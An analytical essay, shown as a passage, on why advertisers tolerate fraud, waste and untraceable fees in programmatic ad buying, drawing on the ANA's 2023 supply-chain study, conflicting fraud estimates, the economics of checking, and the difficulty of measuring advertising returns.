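# Why advertisers put up with fraud, waste and opacity in automated ad buying, and whether firms will do the same with AI agents

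## What advertisers lose in automated buying, and what human review could check

Programmatic buying is the purchase of advertising space through software, mostly by automated auction. The unit sold is the impression, one display of one ad, and nobody at the advertiser decides whether to buy any particular impression. In 2022 advertisers spent about $88 billion this way on the open web (websites, apps and internet television outside the search engines and the large social networks). That was roughly 11 percent of the world's advertising spending, according to the *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body.

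Some of that money pays for audiences that do not exist, some for placements that do the advertiser no good, and some for fees that nobody can trace. Advertisers have known this for years, but by most accounts they kept buying and did not bring people back to check what the software had bought. Their reasons matter outside advertising too, because companies have begun to hand work to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval of each step, and small losses there could be just as hard to see.

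### One impression, from page load to payment

When a reader opens a news page with space for an ad, the publisher's ad server, the program that manages the site's ad space, offers that space through a supply-side platform, which sells space for many publishers. The offer goes to an ad exchange, which collects and ranks bids from many buying tools almost instantly, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*. Supply-side platforms often run auctions themselves, so "exchange" refers to both from here on. In April 2025 a US federal court found Google liable for monopolizing both the exchanges and the publisher ad servers for open-web display ads, according to Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025).

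The exchange sends a bid request, a message describing the ad space, to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers or their agencies. According to Google, a bidder's software analyses the request, selects one of its advertiser clients and answers with an ad and a price, or with an empty bid. All this takes around 100 milliseconds. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* puts the deadline between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and the type of auction, and allows a bidder to miss it on at most 2 percent of requests.

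PPC Land's *real time bidding* explains that the exchange sends separate win and billing notices so that a bidder can distinguish an auction it has won from money it has spent. The money then passes along the same chain, from advertiser to agency to bidding platform to exchange to publisher, and the companies in between take their fees. Many advertisers also hire a verification company, whose software checks whether the ad appeared on screen and whether the visitor looked like a machine, and afterwards only a log entry remains.

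### Fraud, waste and opacity

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) defines ad fraud as practices that misrepresent advertising space, or disguise machines as humans, to steal advertising money. So either no human saw the ad, or the site was not what the seller claimed. 3ve, a network that investigators dismantled in 2018, used both methods. According to figures collected in *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023), it ran on 1.7 million infected computers and 10,000 fake sites, impersonated real publishers in billions of bid requests a day, and cost businesses $29 million.

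The industry's main defence against false site descriptions is ads.txt, a public text file in which each site lists the accounts that may sell its ad space. Papadogiannakis and colleagues checked about 7 million sites for the file in February 2023 and found 185,535 "pools", groups of sites that shared a seller account which should belong to one owner. Pools are often innocent, since a publisher may own several sites. But more than 5,000 of them contained at least one misinformation site, and the median size of those pools was over 330 sites, compared with 4 for all pools. An advertiser that believes it is paying a bookshop's website may be paying a different site.

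With waste, the person is real and the site is honestly described, but the ad is still of little use to the advertiser. It may have loaded further down the page than the reader scrolled, or run on a made-for-advertising site, which exists to carry as many cheap ads as possible. The ANA's preliminary report of June 2023 described such sites as having sensational headlines, clickbait, pop-ups and videos that play automatically. Their visitors are mostly real. The ANA found no meaningful difference in bot traffic between these sites and others, so a fraud detector won't flag most of this waste.

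Opacity means that the advertiser cannot trace some of its money, and so cannot tell whether there was fraud, waste or no problem at all. It hindered the ANA's study from the start. Of the 67 member companies that wanted to join, 46 could not get past the legal and other hurdles to obtain log-level data, which records each impression with its site, price and fees.

The best-known measure of opacity is the "unknown delta", the gap between the money that leaves bidding platforms and the money that exchanges receive. ISBA, the British advertisers' association, put it at 15 percent in 2020 and 3 percent in 2023. The ANA reported zero for impressions that analysts could match one to one across the logs, and concluded that data had gone missing, not money. That conclusion is a little too reassuring, because the zero covers only those impressions, and a second data platform in the same study, using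 a different matching method, left a gap of 17 percent. Complete logs can close the gap, but most of the companies that had asked for their logs did not get them.

### Where the $123 million went

The 21 advertisers that did get through had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023, or about a third of a cent per impression. Analysts followed the money from the moment it entered a bidding platform. For every $1,000, the ANA arrived at this:

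| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transaction costs, mainly fees to bidding platforms and exchanges | $290 |
| Ads that did not stay on screen long enough to count as viewable | $95 |
| Invalid traffic (bots or deception, no real viewer) | $5 |
| Ads whose visibility nobody could measure | $150 |
| Made-for-advertising sites | $100 |
| Impressions that passed every test | $360 |

The lines above the last one add up to 64 cents of each dollar, but not all of that was lost. The $290 bought services such as the auction and targeting data, whether or not the price was fair. Of the $350 spent on poor placements, the ANA treats only $100 (unviewable ads plus invalid traffic) as worthless and leaves each advertiser to value the rest. For example, some video players cannot run the measuring code, but people may still have watched the ads in them attentively. The study left out agency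 fees, however, so less than 36 cents of the advertiser's original dollar reached consumers in the sense of the last line.

Made-for-advertising sites took 15 percent of spending and, because their space is cheap, 21 percent of impressions. (The table has $100 where a reader might expect $150 because the ANA applied the 15 percent to the $710 that reached sellers, and rounded.)

The average participant's ads ran on 44,000 websites and apps (the ANA gives this figure as the average for a campaign), with a range from 3,627 to 222,534. Yet 3,000 sites supplied 86 percent of all impressions. In a comparison on part of the data, the sites outside those 3,000 had twice the invalid traffic of the top 500, and ads on them were 12 percent less viewable. The software bought whatever matched its instructions at the right price, so nobody had chosen all 44,000 sites.

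These findings are a baseline from one period and a small sample of volunteers. The ANA notes that the participants tended to watch their spending closely, so less careful advertisers probably did worse. Three leading bidding platforms (The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo) did not take part.

### Why fraud estimates conflict

Five dollars in a thousand will look very small to anyone who has seen other estimates of ad fraud. Gordon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most industry estimates lay between 10 and 30 percent of digital advertising revenue. Recent figures vary even more. The ANA (2026) put invalid traffic at 0.1 percent of spending in its benchmark for the second quarter of 2026. Tison (2026), in *AI is scaling a billion-dollar fraud problem, and you’re the victim*, gives an average fraud rate of 4.81 percent, from the detection company Spider Labs. The Costello College of Business'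 *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) gives a figure of "upwards of 20 percent" of global ad spending, and Fraudlogix's *The State of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026) gives 20.64 percent of impressions.

Much of the gap comes from measuring traffic at different points in the chain. In the ANA's 2023 study, the publisher, the exchange and the bidding platform had each filtered out suspicious traffic before a purchase, and an advertiser could add a verification company's filter. Invalid traffic made up 0.78 percent of the impressions that remained. The Media Rating Council, which accredits measurement companies, told the ANA that large vendors usually see 1 to 3 percent at this stage. The 2026 benchmark likewise uses the logs of leading advertisers, and traffic blocked before the sale does not appear as spending. The drop since 2023 is hard to read as a trend, because internet television made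 up 41.6 percent of the spending in the 2026 figures, while the earlier study covered mostly display ads. Another reason to treat 0.1 percent as a floor is that it includes only the bots that detection software recognised. The log records a bot that fools the software as a person.

Fraudlogix examined 105.7 billion impressions from 2025 and classed as invalid any that showed a risk signal. These signals include the use of a proxy or VPN, which many real people use. It classed 41 percent of impressions from Microsoft's Edge browser as invalid, which office workers behind company VPNs could partly explain. The company multiplied its overall invalid rate by $180 billion of US programmatic spending to estimate that $37 billion was "at risk". It rightly adds that the actual loss depends on advertisers' verification and on refunds. The calculation does not establish that an advertiser paid for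 any given flagged impression.

Spider Labs counts clicks instead, and its *As AI Ad Buying Expands, Global Fraud Losses Hit $32.6 Billion* (2026) draws on 6.05 billion of them. Its *New Analysis Finds 64.9% of Ad Fraud Comes From Repeat Actors* (2026) applies the company's average fraud rate of 4.81 percent to all US digital advertising revenue, $294.6 billion, to estimate a loss of about $14 billion. The company does not specify in its published summaries how much the ad platforms had already filtered out. Companies that pay for fraud detection are also a poor sample of the whole market, because they may have more fraud than most or may simply worry about it more.

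Vendors' estimates of invalid traffic differ even for the same months, and by too much for them all to be measurements of the same thing. Fraudlogix's *Ad Fraud Statistics* (2026) puts the rate at 18.12 percent for the first quarter of 2026. EMARKETER's *AI-powered ad fraud distorts campaign data as invalid traffic hits 40%* (2026) reports that Anura, another detection company, found 26 percent in January and 31 percent in February. FraudScore's *Mid-Year 2026* (2026) puts the rate at more than half of all analysed traffic in every month from January to June.

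A frightening fraud rate helps detection companies sell protection. Tison handles public relations for Spider Labs, and her article presents the company's 4.81 percent figure as background fact, calling it "2026 research on the subject". A low rate can also help a company sell its services. DoubleVerify, which sells verification, reported a rate of 0.6 percent for North America, down 41 percent, according to PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41 in North America 45 in EMEA* (2026), and a falling rate promotes the filters its customers already pay for. The ANA produces its benchmark with the technology company Fiducia and an arm of the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), which certifies companies against fraud, so a rate near zero reflects well on the organizations that produce it. For waste, the ANA has an incentive to report a high figure, since it promoted its 2023 study with the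 promise of $22 billion in efficiency gains.

Recognisable bots probably take between 0.1 and 3 percent of a large advertiser's spending if it uses filters. There is no good estimate for small advertisers without filters. The 20 percent figure is closer to a count of suspicious-looking traffic than to an estimate of money lost.

### What a person could check

Human review means a person judging a placement, a site or a result before or after money is spent, which can involve very different jobs. Reviewing impressions one by one is impractical. A reviewer would have only a tenth of a second before each sale. After the sale, spending one second on each of the ANA's 35.5 billion impressions would take nearly 5,000 working years, and the reviewer would see only a time, a device, a price and an address, which look the same for a bot as for a person. The Media Rating Council lists human intervention,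 along with advanced analytics, among the ways to identify sophisticated invalid traffic, but this means an analyst using software to look for patterns across many impressions.

Sites are easier for a person to check, because they can open one and look. Clickbait and excessive pop-ups are hard to miss, yet software can be surprisingly bad at detecting them. TAG (2026) estimated that "AI slop", pages mass-produced with AI to earn ad money, took 1.3 to 2.4 percent of open-web programmatic spending in the first quarter of 2026. The slop scored better than clean sites on automated measures, with less invalid traffic (0.05 percent against 0.32) and higher viewability (77.2 percent against 74.9). By TAG's figures, advertisers also paid more for it, at $7.08 per thousand impressions that met the quality standard, against $6.15 for clean sites. A buyer relying on the automated measures would have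 preferred the slop, but might well have changed their mind after reading a few of the articles.

Such reading usually produces an inclusion list, which restricts the ads to approved sites. But the reviewer sees only the site named in the record, and where sellers falsify names or share accounts, the ad may have run somewhere else. The reviewer also can't tell from a respectable page whether its visitors are human.

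Someone can also review the account as a whole, or its results. A standard report from the bidding platform shows how many sites the ads ran on. The reviewer can also check whether the platform's records match those of the exchange and the verification company, and whether sales changed. These checks can reveal untraceable fees, which inspecting a web page cannot. They sometimes reveal fraud too, when a campaign gets a great many clicks but no customers. But fraudsters can fake clicks and even sign-ups, and an honest campaign may also have no visible effect on sales.

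### What counts as tolerance

Tolerance here means continuing to buy, without restoring checks, after learning that part of the money is lost to fraud or waste. An advertiser that has never seen the list of sites where its ads ran doesn't know about the loss, so it isn't tolerating it. Nor is one that discovers 15 percent of its budget went to made-for-advertising sites and draws up an inclusion list, even if it keeps buying as much as before. An advertiser that knows about the loss but only lowers its bids, because it expects some impressions to be worthless, still counts as tolerating it, though bidding less may be sensible.

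There are four possible explanations for why advertisers put up with fraud, waste and opacity. Checking may have cost more than it would have saved. Advertisers may have been unable to measure the loss. The people who could have acted may not have been the ones who bore the loss. Or advertisers may have needed the large audience that cheap automated buying delivers and accepted the losses as part of the price. A fifth view is that the tolerance is overstated, because advertisers did act when they had evidence they could use.

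## The view that checking cost more than the loss

A check on a purchase is worth its cost only if it saves more than that. The saving depends on how often the item is bad, how often the check catches a bad one, and how much a bad one costs the buyer. If f is the share of bad items, d the chance that the check catches one, L the loss per bad item and c the cost of checking a single item, the check pays when

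f × d × L > c

Suppose one invoice in fifty is false, a clerk spots half of the false ones, and each costs the company $1,000. Checking an invoice then saves $10 on average, so a clerk paid $20 an hour can spend up to half an hour on each before the check costs more than it saves. If a false invoice costs only $10, the limit is 18 seconds. On the view that checking cost more than the loss, ad impressions are like the $10 invoices, but with far less money at stake in each.

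Economists call the general problem costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, showed that when only one of two parties can see how a venture turned out and an audit costs money, they would agree in advance on a range of outcomes that nobody audits. A firm that issues a bond, for example, pays a fixed sum whatever it has earned, and the lender examines the books only if the firm says it cannot pay. Insurance deductibles follow the same logic, since small losses go uninsured and nobody spends money proving them. Townsend also found that auditing at random can leave both parties better off than auditing by a fixed rule.

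His result supports leaving many things unchecked, but only if the firm has nothing to gain by lying about them. This holds in his result because the firm owes the same amount for every outcome in the range that nobody audits. Automated ad buying doesn't meet this condition, because a website paid for each impression it reports earns money from fake ones, most easily where nobody checks.

### Why the best level of fraud is not zero

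The best argument for tolerating some fraud comes from card payments. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, McKenzie puts the cost of purchases with stolen card details at $10 billion to $20 billion a year and notes that merchants mostly absorb it as a business expense, like rent. They could eliminate almost all of it by meeting every customer in person, but they would sell very little. Even an extra field on a checkout form drives away some honest buyers. A sensible merchant therefore adds checks until the next one would lose more in honest sales than it would save in fraud. That point varies by business. A streaming service with a 90 percent margin loses little when a thief signs up, while a shop selling Apple hardware loses an expensive device and so needs much stricter checks.

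According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, the same idea is central to Dan Davies's book *Lying for Money*, which treats fraud as an equilibrium phenomenon.

Advertisers can make an even stronger version of this argument, because a bad impression costs them a fraction of a cent and they lose no goods. Stricter checks would also shut out some small, honest sites and take up staff time that could be spent making better ads.

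The best level of fraud is above zero, but that does not mean the actual level is close to it. A merchant can see what its leniency costs because the card issuer claims the money back, usually automatically. An advertiser gets no such notice when it pays for fake viewers. McKenzie's merchant also loses its own money, and he accepts that regulation may be needed where a company takes risks at other people's expense.

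### A third of a cent against five seconds of work

Having a person check a single ad impression costs more than the impression itself. Advertisers in the ANA (2023) study paid about $0.0035 per impression, while five seconds of a reviewer's time at $20 an hour costs about $0.028, roughly eight times as much. The review would lose money even if every impression were fake and the reviewer never made a mistake. Reviewing all 35.5 billion impressions in the study would take about 49 million hours and cost nearly $1 billion, to protect $123 million in ad spending.

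Even with cheaper labour, reviewing each impression would cost more than the loss. At $2 an hour, five seconds of a reviewer's time costs about $0.0028, which is less than the price of the impression. But if 15 percent of spending is wasted, the advertiser loses an average of only about $0.0005 per impression, less than a fifth of the cost of the review. The value of d is also close to zero, because a bot's record looks like a person's.

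Human review can be worth its cost when reviewers examine something larger than a single impression, or only cases that are already suspicious. Google does both, according to *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* by Chen, Kumar and Ray. Its automatic filters handle simple, known kinds of fraud, and its staff use weeks of data to review cases that advertisers or the filters have flagged. Suppose a flagged publisher has earned $5,000, there is a one-in-ten chance that it is cheating, and a reviewer would detect the cheating half the time. The review is then worth $250, enough to pay for more than twelve hours of work at $20 an hour.

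### The same calculation for sites

Advertisers could have reviewed sites instead. The average campaign in the ANA's study ran on 44,000 sites, and reviewing each one for two minutes would take about 1,470 hours and cost about $29,000. The average participant spent $5.9 million, and the 15 percent that went to made-for-advertising sites comes to roughly $880,000. The review would pay for itself if it saved little more than 3 percent of that amount.

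A reviewer wouldn't need to open most of the sites, because 3,000 of them supplied 86 percent of the impressions in the study. If an average participant's spending was concentrated in the same way, checking those 3,000 would take 100 hours, cost $2,000 and cover about $5 million of that spending. The other 41,000 sites would have received about $20 each. At 15 percent waste, the expected loss would be $3 per site, while checking each one would cost 67 cents in labour. Checking them would still be worthwhile, but only if the reviewer caught at least two in nine of the bad ones. It would be simpler to stop buying on those sites, though the advertiser would lose any real readers they had.

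These sums depend on several assumptions, and most of them flatter the review:

- They treat an ad on a made-for-advertising site as worthless. If the ads were worth half of what they cost, the loss would be $0.44 million.
- They count money as rescued when it moves to a better site. Better sites charge more, so the advertiser will end up with fewer impressions for the same budget.
- They assume that the reviewer recognises a bad site on sight, and that the ad really ran on the site named in the record.
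- They cover one campaign. An advertiser with several may have more sites to review, though the 222,534 sites at the top of the study's range would still cost only about $148,000.
- They leave out managers, software and arguments with the agency about which sites to drop.

Sites also change, and new ones appear, so one review is not enough. Repeating the full review every month for the five months of spending the study covered would cost about $147,000. The labour would cost as much as the whole $0.88 million only if the advertiser repeated the review about every five days.

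Under sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, the full review would cost more than the loss. Five rounds at $100 an hour would cost about $730,000, compared with $440,000 at stake if the ads were worth half their price. But even at that wage, five rounds on the top 3,000 sites would cost only $50,000, and they would cover most of the loss if the waste was roughly proportional to impressions across sites. At least one advertiser, the bank JPMorgan Chase, has had people go through the sites where its ads ran.

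The cost argument is stronger for small advertisers, because the cost of a review depends on the number of sites, while the benefit depends on the size of the budget. A company that advertises on 44,000 sites and wastes 15 percent of its spending has to spend about $196,000 on those ads before a full review pays for itself. A company that spends $10,000 wastes $1,500 at the same rate, which would pay for a review of 2,250 sites. Small advertisers could share the work, since whether a page is clickbait doesn't depend on whose ad is on it, but someone would have to organise that.

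### What a sample costs

An advertiser that doubts whether 15 percent applies to its own campaign doesn't need to review every site to find out. It can draw 1,000 placements at random and have someone open each one. At two minutes each, the work takes 33 hours and costs about $670. If the true share is 15 percent, the sample will, 19 times out of 20, give a figure within about 2.2 percentage points of it:

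1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The formula does not include the size of the campaign, so a sample of 1,000 is practically as good for the 1.7 billion impressions of an average participant as for one million. This is the main reason the volume of automated buying is a poor excuse for not checking any of it.

The advertiser has to sample placements in proportion to their cost, so that one that cost twice as much is twice as likely to be picked. Sampling all impressions with equal probability would estimate the share of impressions, which was 21 percent in the ANA's study, rather than the share of spending. The advertiser can draw the sample from a report of spending by site, so it doesn't need log-level data, which are hard to get.

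The sample tells the advertiser whether to pay for measures that would recover money. Even at the low end of the range, 12.8 percent, the average participant would have been sending about $750,000 to made-for-advertising sites, which would easily have justified spending $29,000 on a full review. If the reviewer had found no bad placements among the 1,000, the advertiser could have been fairly confident that the share was below 0.3 percent and spent its time on something else.

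Sampling has limits that a bigger sample won't fix. A reviewer who misses one bad site in five will report 12 percent instead of 15. Sampling is also not much use against bots. At the rate the ANA found, a sample of 1,000 impressions would contain about eight invalid ones, and a person looking at the pages would probably recognise none of them.

The simple rule also leaves out the cheating that random checks can deter. If a site forfeits a month's earnings when it fails a spot check, it has to worry about every page it shows, even though the reviewer will look at very few. Sampling is therefore somewhat more valuable than the rule implies, provided the buyer can withhold the money.

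The tiny price of an impression is a good explanation for why advertisers don't review each one, but it cannot explain why a company spending millions would not review the sites where its ads run, or at least have someone look at a thousand placements.

### Is the fraud already in the price?

Another argument that checking was not worthwhile is that advertisers had already paid less to make up for the fraud. If a buyer values an impression seen by a human at v and expects a share f of impressions to be fake, it should bid (1 − f)v. For example, a buyer that values a thousand human impressions at $5 and expects 20 percent to be fake bids $4 per thousand. If that estimate is right, it gets 800 human impressions, which are worth $4 to it, so it loses nothing to the fraud.

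Honest publishers lose money, though. Their impressions are all human and worth $5 per thousand, but the buyer cannot tell these publishers from the others and pays $4. For every 1,000 impressions sold, the fraudsters get 80 cents for their 200 fakes, and the honest publishers get $3.20 for the other 800 instead of $4. In this simple case, all of the fraudsters' income comes at the honest publishers' expense.

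Wilbur and Zhu, in *Click Fraud*, proved a version of this for search ads, where the advertiser pays per click. In their model, two advertisers compete for one slot, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid for each click. Suppose the slot brings 80 genuine clicks, each worth $1 to the runner-up. Without fraud, the runner-up bids $1 a click and the winner pays $80. If both advertisers know there will also be 20 fake clicks, the runner-up bids 80 cents, and the winner pays that for each of 100 clicks, which is again $80. The advertisers' profits and the search engine's revenue stay the same. Gordon and colleagues note that Google has since moved its display ads to auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. The logic should still apply, because a known fraud rate lowers every bidder's value per click by the same proportion.

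Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, gave the most notorious version of the argument at Stanford in March 2006. He said advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less, so there was "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Bloggers took this for company policy. Ghosemajumder (2006), in *"Let click fraud happen"?*, replied for Google that they had ignored the context. Internet News' *Click Fraud And Google's Context* partly supports him, since Schmidt had begun by asking the audience to imagine that click fraud was rampant and Google did not police it. The quotation is therefore unfair as a description of Google, and the economic argument holds only if advertisers know what share of clicks is fraudulent.

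Buyers don't know how much traffic is invalid, as the conflicting estimates show. If a buyer values a thousand human impressions at $5 and expects 5 percent of traffic to be invalid, it bids $4.75 per thousand impressions. If the true rate is 20 percent, only 800 of each thousand are human, so it pays $5.94 per thousand human impressions, 19 percent more than they are worth to it.

Wilbur and Zhu found that their result no longer holds when the number of fake clicks is uncertain. Advertisers then cap their budgets to protect themselves. If the two bidders value the slot about equally, the search engine earns less than it would without fraud. But a company bidding on its own brand name may value the slot so much more than its rival does that it sets no cap, and then fraud can transfer some of its profit to the search engine. *Click Fraud* therefore recommends that a neutral third party audit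 the search engines' detection systems. *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets* (Mungamuru and Weis, 2008) uses a model to reach the more reassuring conclusion that ad networks do have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively, but advertisers would still not know how many of their clicks are fake.

Pricing in fraud also fails when fraud differs from site to site and a rival knows where it is. Take two sites of equal size, one with no fraud and one where 60 percent of the impressions are fake. A buyer that knows only the 30 percent average will bid 0.7v per impression on both, where v is the value of a real impression. If it wins equally often on each, it breaks even. But a better-informed rival will bid close to v on the fraud-free site and no more than 0.4v on the other. The uninformed buyer will then win mostly on the bad site, paying 0.7v for impressions worth an average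 of 0.4v.

An average bid also does little to discourage cheating. When thousands of sites share one price, a site that adds fake clicks keeps its share of the proceeds and barely moves the price. Wilbur and Zhu suggest letting advertisers bid separately on each site, so that a cheating site would lower only its own price. According to Chen and colleagues, advertisers on ad networks such as Google's generally cannot do this, and their performance reports combine results across publishers. Buyers on an exchange have more freedom, because the bid request names the site, but someone would have to check 44,000 sites to get a value of f for each.

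There is some evidence on how well prices adjusted, at least for waste. The ANA's shares of spending and impressions imply that an impression on a made-for-advertising site cost about a third less than one elsewhere. That discount would be fair if an ad on such a site were worth two thirds as much as an ad elsewhere, but few people who have read the sites would value it that highly. By TAG's figures, ads on AI slop sites cost more than ads on clean sites, when they should have cost less.

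### When stricter detection backfires

So far the cost of a check has meant the reviewer's wages. A check can also do damage by rejecting honest traffic, a problem Chen and colleagues modeled in *Management Science*. In their model, an ad network first decides how strict its fraud detection will be and how much to pay publishers. Dishonest publishers then choose how much fake traffic to produce, and honest ones decide whether to join the network. Finally, advertisers adjust what they will pay per charged click or impression to v times the valid share, following the same pricing-in rule as before.

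The amount of fake traffic x that a dishonest publisher produces in this model is

x = p × (1 − s(1 + w)) / 2g

where p is the payment per click or impression, s the share of fake traffic that the network catches, w the size of the penalty relative to the payment, and g a measure of how costly fakes are to produce. Higher pay attracts fraud, while detection and penalties discourage it. But the network cannot raise s for free, because in the model the share of honest traffic that it wrongly rejects rises in step with the share of fraud that it catches.

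In one of the paper's numerical examples, the network makes the most profit by catching 76 percent of the fakes from publishers it believes are honest and 83 percent from those it suspects. By the paper's formulas, it also rejects 25 to 28 percent of the honest traffic it screens. To make fraud unprofitable, it would have to catch 95 percent of the fakes, and would then reject 32 percent of the honest traffic. The inputs are illustrative and don't measure the accuracy of real filters, but the example shows how a network can make more profit by tolerating some fraud than by eliminating it. Because the network maximises its own profit, the level of fraud that suits it may not suit its advertisers.

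Honest publishers may leave the network if its filter rejects a quarter of their traffic. The network therefore sometimes does best by making detection stricter and paying publishers more, even though higher pay also makes fraud more attractive.

More surprisingly, *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* concludes that reducing the number of bad publishers may fail to reduce fraud and may even hurt the network's profit. With fewer cheats, the network has less reason to be strict, so it can relax its detection (s) and raise its payments (p), and each remaining cheat then produces more fraud. In a made-up example, if ten cheats with one million fake clicks each become five with three million each, fraud rises by half. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen under some conditions, not that it usually does.

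Advertisers still have reason to review sites despite this result. Fraud rises in the model because the network relaxes its fraud detection after the purge. When one advertiser drops 40,000 sites from its own campaign, the network's detection and payments stay the same unless many others do likewise. The cheats on those sites also stop getting that advertiser's money. Chen told the Costello College of Business that advertisers who rely only on the network's reports may be at risk and should audit the performance of their ads with third-party tools.

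## The view that advertisers could not measure the loss

On this view, advertisers kept buying because they could not see how much they were losing. A company that orders a hundred crates and receives eighty can count them, but an advertiser buys strangers' attention in the hope that some of it will lead to sales, so it can lose a fifth of what it paid for without noticing anything unusual. Without a rough idea of how much money goes to bad sites, an advertiser cannot make the case for reviewing them.

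### Why sales figures did not show the waste

A retailer's sales rise and fall with the season, its prices and its competitors. Fraud that takes the same share of the budget every month doesn't show up as a dip in sales, because the retailer has no month without fraud to compare. To learn what its ads achieve, the retailer has to show them to one randomly chosen group of people, withhold them from another, and compare what the two groups buy.

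Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 such experiments, in which large US retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital ads. Although most experiments reached millions of customers, the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 25 percent might really have lost a quarter of its money or made a 75 percent profit.

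The paper's earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), examines what each of the 25 experiments could have detected. Ten were large enough to show reliably whether the ads had any effect. Only three could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10 percent return.

Returns on advertising are hard to measure because purchases are rare and very uneven. The draft describes a representative retail campaign, using median figures from the experiments. Over two weeks a customer spends $7 on average, but most customers buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. The ads cost 14 cents per customer. If they raise sales by 35 cents per customer and half of that is profit, the retailer earns 17.5 cents, a healthy return of 25 percent. To measure that return, the retailer has to detect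 a 35-cent increase in average spending despite the large variation between customers.

The number of people it needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of sales and δ the effect to be detected. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. With σ = $75 and δ = $0.35, n is about 720,000.

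Suppose that a fifth of the ads go to bots or to parts of pages that nobody reaches, and the effect on sales falls in proportion, from 35 cents to 28. The retailer then earns 14 cents per customer, exactly what it paid for the ads, so the waste has wiped out its profit. To detect the missing 7 cents, it would have to compare this campaign with one free of waste, which means it would already have to know which placements were good. Because 7 cents is a fifth of 35, each group would have to be 25 times as big, or about 18 million people. Ads for both groups would cost about $5 million, not much less than the average participant in the ANA's study spent in five months. To detect a loss of one tenth, each group would need 72 million people.

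Some refinements help, but not enough. In the experiments that Lewis and Rao studied, controlling for customers' past purchases removed up to 40 percent of the variance, which would cut the 18 million to about 11 million. Tracking sales for longer can make the test less powerful, because each extra week adds as much noise as the week before while the effect of the ads fades. Lewis and Rao calculate that this happens when the ads' effect in the extra week is below half the average of the earlier weeks. If the ads raise sales by 5 percent in the first week and 2 percent in the second, a third week is worth including only if the effect is still above 1.75 percent.

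Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A company with few customers may well notice the extra sales when it starts advertising. It is therefore less plausible that small advertisers could not measure their returns, though they have a better excuse than large ones for not reviewing thousands of sites.

### Measures that rewarded the wrong traffic

Advertisers that couldn't detect an ad's effect on their sales used substitute measures, such as clicks, viewability and purchases credited to the ad. These are cheap to record and quickly available, but fraud can inflate all of them.

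In a made-up example, an advertiser pays $500 for 100,000 impressions on each of two sites. All visitors to the first site are human, and they click on 0.2 percent of the ads, a typical rate for display ads. The advertiser gets 200 clicks at $2.50 each. Half the visitors to the second site are bots, which click on 1 percent of the ads they are shown. That site delivers 100 human clicks and 500 fake ones, so a click appears to cost 83 cents, but each human click costs $5. Software that moves the budget to wherever clicks are cheapest will keep sending more money to the second site.

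Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, defend click rates as a quick way to compare similar ads from one firm, provided that a higher rate is always better. Bots violate that condition, and they can also make an ad count as viewable, because the measuring code records whether the ad was on a screen, not whether anyone looked at it.

Judging ads by purchases should reduce the problem of bots, which rarely buy anything, but someone still has to decide which ad gets credit for each sale. A common rule credits the last ad the buyer clicked or saw. Under a last-view rule, a clickbait site that shows dozens of ads to every visitor will often have shown the last one, including to people who had already decided to buy. Malware that loads ads invisibly on a real customer's computer could get credit the same way. Lewis and colleagues describe a more elaborate rule,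 which gives the first and last ads 40 percent of the credit each and divides the rest among those in between. They conclude that none of these rules necessarily gives an unbiased measure of what the ads achieved.

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can overstate the ad's effect, because people who spend more time online see more ads and also do more of everything else online. The president of comScore, a large measurement company, nevertheless called this method "straightforward" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008 and reported improvements of as much as 300 percent. In one case that Lewis and colleagues describe, searches for a brand roughly doubled among people who saw its ad that day. They rose almost as much among people randomly assigned to see an unrelated ad, so the ad itself raised searches by 5.1 percent.

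Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can also understate the ad's effect. In an experiment with about 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer, the ads raised sales by nearly 5 percent, though the result was too noisy to be statistically significant. When the researchers ignored their control group and compared viewers with non-viewers, the ads appeared to reduce sales by three times as much, because heavy users of Yahoo, where the ads ran, happened to buy less from this retailer. An advertiser therefore can't correct its estimates by marking them down by a fixed percentage.

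Clicks would not have shown this retailer the effect of its ads either. In a more precise estimate from the same data, 93 percent of the effect came from purchases in shops, and 78 percent came from people who saw the ads and never clicked. An advertiser judging by clicks would see no value in people who respond this way and would rate a clicking bot highly.

### A product that buyers cannot judge

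A credence good is what economists call a product or service whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, since a driver whose car runs well again doesn't know whether it needed all the new parts. Lewis and Rao compare advertising to vitamin supplements. In a trial that followed 39,876 healthy women for 12 years, the effect of vitamin E on heart attacks could have been anything from a 23 percent reduction in risk to an 18 percent increase. If heart attacks cost $1 million each, that range spans $192 million, while the vitamins cost $2.1 million.

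In such a market, bad products don't lose customers quickly. Lewis and Rao describe the "selective pressure" on advertising budgets as weak, and they find that similar companies spend very differently. The online broker ETrade spent 12.6 percent of its revenue on advertising, nearly seven times the share at TD Ameritrade, which reported the same gross margin. Lewis and Rao acknowledge that there could be other reasons for the gap, but if one of the two brokers was spending far too much or too little, its results evidently didn't force it to change.

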